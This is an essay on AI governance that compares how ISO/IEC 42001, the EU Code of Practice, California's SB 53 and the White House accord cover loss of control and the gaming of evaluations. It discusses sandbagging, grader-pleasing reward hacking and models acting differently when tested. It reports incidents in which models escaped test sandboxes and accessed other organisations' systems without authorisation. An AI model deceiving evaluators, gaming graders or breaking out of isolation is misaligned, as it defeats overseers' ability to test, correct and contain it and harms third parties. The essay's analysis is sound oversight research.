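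The Code describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and evading oversight among its possible causes. It also requires developers to try to keep a model from deceiving them during an evaluation, for example by "sandbagging" (deliberately doing worse than it can).

The Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Developers send it a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. They also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. They must normally bring in independent evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

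California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a binding law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and that took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a model evading the control of its developer or user.

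SB 53 also requires developers to report a model that uses deceptive techniques to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The duty does not apply when the model does so in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, presumably because developers would otherwise have a reason not to run those tests. California's emergency services office receives the reports, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require an outside audit. Before passing the bill, legislators removed a requirement for yearly audits starting in 2030.

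Developers' own frameworks vary more. OpenAI's 2025 version treated sandbagging and undermining safeguards as threats to study, but set no thresholds for them. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version covered models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described alignment tests and close monitoring when the company deploys models internally, before public release. The developer does most of the checking, sometimes with testers it has invited.

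| Instrument | Loss of control | Deception or gaming of evaluations | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Not named | Not named | Certification body |
| Draft prEN 18228 | No clause title | No clause title, though real-world testing might reveal it | The provider, for most high-risk uses |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Always assessed | Named as a cause of loss of control and as a problem in testing | AI Office, and usually independent evaluators |
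| SB 53 | Covered if the harm could be catastrophic | Developers must report serious cases outside tests | State authorities; no compulsory audit |
| Developers' frameworks | Covered by leading developers | Covered to varying degrees | Mostly the developer |

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit of an ordinary company therefore includes little or no scrutiny of catastrophic and alignment failures for added requirements to crowd out. The instruments that do cover these failures contain no climate sentence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are unusual in both holding ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and writing frontier frameworks. Crowding out is most likely at companies like these, if it happens at all.

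Besides the four risks, the Code requires developers to consider a broad list that ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) summarises as public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. The examples range from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. The Code's drafters kept the worst dangers from being overlooked in this list by naming four that a developer can never skip. The AI committee could do the same in ISO/IEC 42001 without deleting anything from the standard.

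### A failure that a process audit could miss

A process audit examines how a company works rather than how its models behave, so it could miss failures such as a model that has learned to aim for high scores from its grader. In reinforcement learning, a developer's software scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to work out what the grader rewards.

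These two lessons usually produce the same behaviour because a grader normally rewards good work. To tell them apart, engineers need a case in which the grader rewards something users don't want. For example, if the grader rewards confident answers even when they are wrong, a model that bluffs may have learned to seek high grades.

Suppose a company with a sound management system trains a customer service model on graders' scores. The company has defined its verification measures, as ISO/IEC 42001 provides, and the model passes them. The auditor finds a test plan, signed results and an engineer who can explain both. But a model that has learned to please graders rather than help customers would also pass, and its high scores would result from that failure. To detect the failure, someone would have to test the model in cases where pleasing the grader conflicts with helping the customer, and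 more time spent on the paperwork would not replace that test.

Even that would not settle the matter, because the model might behave differently in an artificial conflict than with real customers. Siding with a grader is also far from causing a catastrophe. But that tendency would make a company's other safety tests less trustworthy, so a serious auditor would want to know about it.

A process audit under ISO/IEC 42001 could still help, but only if the company had already decided to look for alignment failures. If its list of controls included a test for grader-pleasing behaviour, the auditor could check that engineers ran the test and acted on the result.

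### Auditors' hours

The dilution claim is also strongest for a control that the company adds itself, because only then is there something to crowd out. Under one option in the rules on audit time, auditors get 48 extra minutes for each such control. Suppose they spend all of it on the test for grader-pleasing behaviour. The climate sentence might take two minutes. If that time were spread over the whole audit, the test would lose between one and two seconds. If it all came from the test, 46 minutes would remain.

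A policy duty that takes more time is more likely to crowd out scrutiny. If an accessibility duty took two or three hours and the auditors were running late, they could give up all 48 minutes meant for reviewing tests of grader-pleasing behaviour. They might well choose to cut that item, since the testing is hard to follow and a short entry in the audit report would look much the same as a careful one. So crowding out through auditors' hours is possible, but only when a company has added a relevant control, a separate policy duty takes real work, and the auditors get no extra time for it. There is no published example of all three happening together.

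The European instruments mostly lack this mechanism. For example, a provider that assesses its own hiring tool has no auditor with limited hours. The AI Office must read the model reports that developers send it, and a developer could fill its report with the less severe risks on the Code's broad list. That would come closer to crowding out scrutiny of serious failures than anything involving the climate sentence, although the Office can ask for more information and does not charge for its time by the day.

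### The company's own effort

Companies also have limited attention, and they probably give far more of it to safety than their auditors do. An audit might affect how they divide it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, provides the standard economic model of this problem. In the model, an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, paying more for a measurable task draws effort away from the others. One of their examples is a teacher who spends less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking because their pay depends on test scores. In such cases, the employer may do better to pay a fixed salary.

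The worker here is a company, and the auditor measures some of its tasks. A simplified version of the model shows what matters. Let *m* be the effort that an added requirement takes, and *t* the effort the company puts into testing whether its model games evaluations. The auditor does not measure *t*, but each unit is worth *b* to the company, which may fear an accident or a lawsuit. Let the total cost of the effort be

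½*m*² + ½*t*² + *kmt*

The number *k* says how far the two tasks compete. It is high if the same overworked person does both and zero if separate teams do them. The company increases *t* until one more unit costs as much as it is worth, which happens when *t* + *km* = *b*. So, as long as the result is not negative,

*t* = *b* − *km*

If *b* = 1 and a light requirement has *m* = 0.05, testing (*t*) falls from 1 to 0.975, or by 2.5%, when the tasks compete fairly strongly (*k* = 0.5). With separate teams (*k* = 0), it does not fall. If the company never had a reason to test for gaming (*b* = 0), *t* is zero with or without the new requirement.

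*k* can also be negative, meaning that the added task makes the other one easier. A developer that records the energy used in every training run, for instance, might notice unauthorised computing jobs, which could be the first sign of a model acting outside its limits. With *k* = −0.5, testing in the example rises by 2.5%. Whether cross-cutting requirements help or harm therefore depends on the tasks and on who does them. The amounts are invented, but the direction of each effect follows from the model.

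There is good evidence that people respond to measurement in this way. In a study of Chicago's public schools, Brian Jacob (2005) found that after the city began judging schools and pupils on reading and mathematics tests, teachers shifted effort away from science and social studies, which had lower stakes. But low scores in Chicago could put a school on probation or make a pupil repeat a year. The climate question carries almost no stakes, because a company can answer "no" and Croft, who helped introduce it, expected hardly any nonconformities. Companies therefore have little reason to shift much effort towards it.

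The tasks compete most at companies that do the least to look for alignment failures. In a ten-person firm that resells a chatbot, one manager may handle climate, accessibility and AI risk, so *k* is high, but the firm would not have tested for grader-pleasing behaviour anyway. Frontier developers do run alignment tests, but the researchers who run them are unlikely to be the people who fill in forms about flooding.

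If audits do divert effort from dangerous failures, the AI requirements themselves probably account for most of it. An auditor can check whether a company has a risk register, an impact assessment, a statement of applicability and documents for up to 38 controls. Producing them takes weeks, and some of that work needs the same engineers who could be testing the model. This paperwork would remain even if every cross-cutting requirement were deleted, and Holmström and Milgrom's argument applies to it much more strongly than to the climate sentence.

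### Committee drafting time

Added requirements could also crowd out attention to dangerous failures before any audit, while a committee is still writing the standard. The climate sentence in ISO/IEC 42001 can't have caused gaps in the final draft's coverage of failures such as loss of control, because it was added after the AI committee had finished that draft.

In Europe, no published explanation for JTC 21's delays attributes them to environmental or accessibility work. JTC 21's risk management standard was still a draft more than three years after the Commission's first request. By comparison, the chairs responsible for the Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter wrote that they had finished it nine months after their appointment. The drafters produced this detailed chapter on severe risks even though the Code also covers copyright, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.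 However, copyright has its own chapter, and the drafters worked in separate groups.

This comparison suggests that giving different subjects to different people protects each subject better than keeping some of them out of the document. It can't isolate the effect of breadth, though, because the Code's chairs had two advantages that JTC 21 lacked. The Commission appointed the chairs, who didn't need votes from dozens of national bodies, and they were writing for a few large developers.

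The drafters did narrow the Code's list of named systemic risks. Early drafts included infringement of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, but the final list has only four risks and omits it. Someone worried about dilution might see this as a success, since each remaining risk can get more attention. Rights advocates could fairly reply that the drafters had crowded out their subject. Rights remained in the broad list, so developers still have to consider them but no longer have to assess them every time.

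### Other reasons for thin coverage

If crowding out explains little of the gap in ISO/IEC 42001 and the European drafts, the most obvious other explanation in Europe is the law. The AI Act puts high-risk systems and general-purpose models under different rules, and the European Commission asked JTC 21 for standards on high-risk systems. JTC 21 left loss of control mostly to others because legislators had assigned it to them. The Commission describes standards and codes of practice as similar tools for different obligations. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) follows the same division, stating that its chapter is relevant for certain models "and not AI systems".

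This division of labour is sensible, but it can leave a gap between the companies' tests. A hospital might buy a high-risk diagnostic system built on a general-purpose model. The model's developer tests for deception in general, and the system's provider tests for errors in diagnosis. If the model behaves differently when it recognises a hospital's test cases, each company could reasonably assume that the other had checked for this.

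ISO/IEC 42001 cannot be excused on the same grounds. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, including frontier developers, and ISO has not assigned severe risks to a companion standard for them. Most organisations will never train a model that could escape human control, and a clause on deception would have looked strange to a firm that uses AI to sort invoices. But the standard could have limited such a clause to the largest developers or the most advanced models, as SB 53 does with thresholds for revenue and training computation, and as the Code does with its category of systemic risk.

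In 2023, though, the drafters would have had trouble saying what such a clause should require. ISO/IEC allow only requirements that someone can verify, and nobody had a settled test for a model that pleases its grader. The methods are still changing quickly. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk, with dangers now appearing during development itself. It hopes to establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". If the coverage is thin because the subject is young, it should improve at the next revision, and that explanation will be weaker if it doesn't.

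The delay could be longer in Europe because JTC 21's draft does not necessarily require providers to take account of experimental research. But the Code's signatories recognise that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art". Frontier developers could therefore adopt a new test for deception years before the companies that build products on their models do.

A shortage of expertise only partly explains why the standard has no clause on deception. ISO/IEC wrote its rules for auditors to fit the existing standard, and those rules include no training on dangerous capabilities. If a clause on deception existed, certification bodies would have a reason to hire people who could check it. Adding one might still achieve little at first, because auditors with a security background would check only that a document headed "deception testing" existed.

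Industry influence is the hardest explanation to assess because people seldom record it. Large companies supply many of the experts who write standards, and Corporate Europe Observatory has complained about their dominance. Companies' own frameworks discuss loss of control, so they are not simply trying to keep it out of print. They may be willing to discuss severe risks but resist outsiders who can check them and impose consequences. The frameworks include few outside checks, and California's legislators dropped the compulsory audit from SB 53. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the legislators may have had other reasons, such as a shortage of qualified auditors.

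Under any of these explanations, coverage of catastrophic and alignment failures would be thin whether or not a standard contained cross-cutting requirements. If those requirements crowded out scrutiny, standards without them should cover such failures better. But the last draft of ISO/IEC 42001 before the climate sentence was added covered them no better than the published version, and NIST's framework included a strong statement on catastrophic risk alongside passages on diversity and the environment. Both cases are evidence against crowding out, though two cases can't rule it out in general.

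### What a management system can catch

Supporters of management systems have a good reply to the criticism that process audits are a poor substitute for testing models. They argue that many serious failures involve people who knew about a problem and did nothing. A test can find a dangerous behaviour, but someone has to receive the result, have the authority to stop a release, and record what happened so that the next team learns from it.

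ISO/IEC 42001 covers much of this. Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities, and clause 10.2 requires the organisation to correct nonconformities and deal with their causes. The controls in Annex A include a way for staff to report concerns, event logs for AI systems, and a plan for telling users about incidents. All of these would apply to deception, although none refers to it.

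Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar testing incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In OpenAI's case, the model behind a breach at the AI company Hugging Face had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The companies could disclose these alignment-relevant failures only because someone noticed, recorded and reported them.

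The New York Times also reported in September 2026, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An auditor needs no knowledge of machine learning to ask who received a warning, what they decided and why. If the report is accurate, a process audit with access to those warnings might have caught this failure, which a technical evaluation of the model would not have done.

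Instruments written specifically for severe risks also include management requirements, which suggests that such requirements need not crowd out scrutiny of those risks. The Code requires developers to allocate responsibility for systemic risk within the company, with oversight by senior management where appropriate. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. A management standard with better questions about severe risks would closely resemble these instruments.

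The reply has two weaknesses. First, a company can follow its procedure and still make a reckless decision, because ISO/IEC 42001 lets management accept the remaining risk. Second, an incident log contains only what somebody noticed, so a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test may leave no entry until it does serious harm. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues (2026) at the Centre for the Governance of AI propose a way to combine the two kinds of scrutiny. They argue that embedded assessments can go deeper into risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices. These assessors could follow up both a strange test result and the email dismissing it.

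### The White House accord

The largest American developers have promised outside audits. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation, although Trump called it morally binding.

According to Mascellino, the accord describes four layers of control. Companies should have internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. This differs from other management systems only in its subject, so it supports the argument that such systems are useful against severe risks.

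The accord covers a narrow range of subjects. Its controls are meant to monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and to keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. The published accounts mention no climate, accessibility or diversity requirement, so the auditor has no cross-cutting duties to divert attention from these risks, at least for now. "Alignment" is broad enough to include deception and the gaming of evaluations, but the accounts do not mention any requirement that the auditor test for either.

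The accord had no dates until early December, when the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
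| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a dated plan for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The order is awkward because each company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. An early start could be useful if the auditor comments on drafts of the standards, but an auditor who helps design the controls would later be judging its own work. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. "Minimum internal standards" suggests that each company sets its own, so two companies could meet every deadline with very different levels of safety.

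The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. If an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope that leaves out major risks, customers may mistake a favourable report for a wider endorsement. Desai runs the firm that audits AWS against ISO/IEC 42001 and would benefit from stricter accreditation rules, but the objection is sound. Limiting the subjects a standard covers keeps out distractions, but an audit that examines only part of those subjects can still leave out the serious risks.

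Desai also argues that the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who can examine controls and evidence. Neither group is automatically qualified to do the other's job. A company short of time in December might find it easiest to hire the firm that already certifies its management system, and the published terms don't appear to prevent this. The auditors might then use their usual checklist, including the question about climate change. Removing that question would save them a couple of minutes, but the checklist would still lack a question about whether the model was optimizing for its grader's approval.
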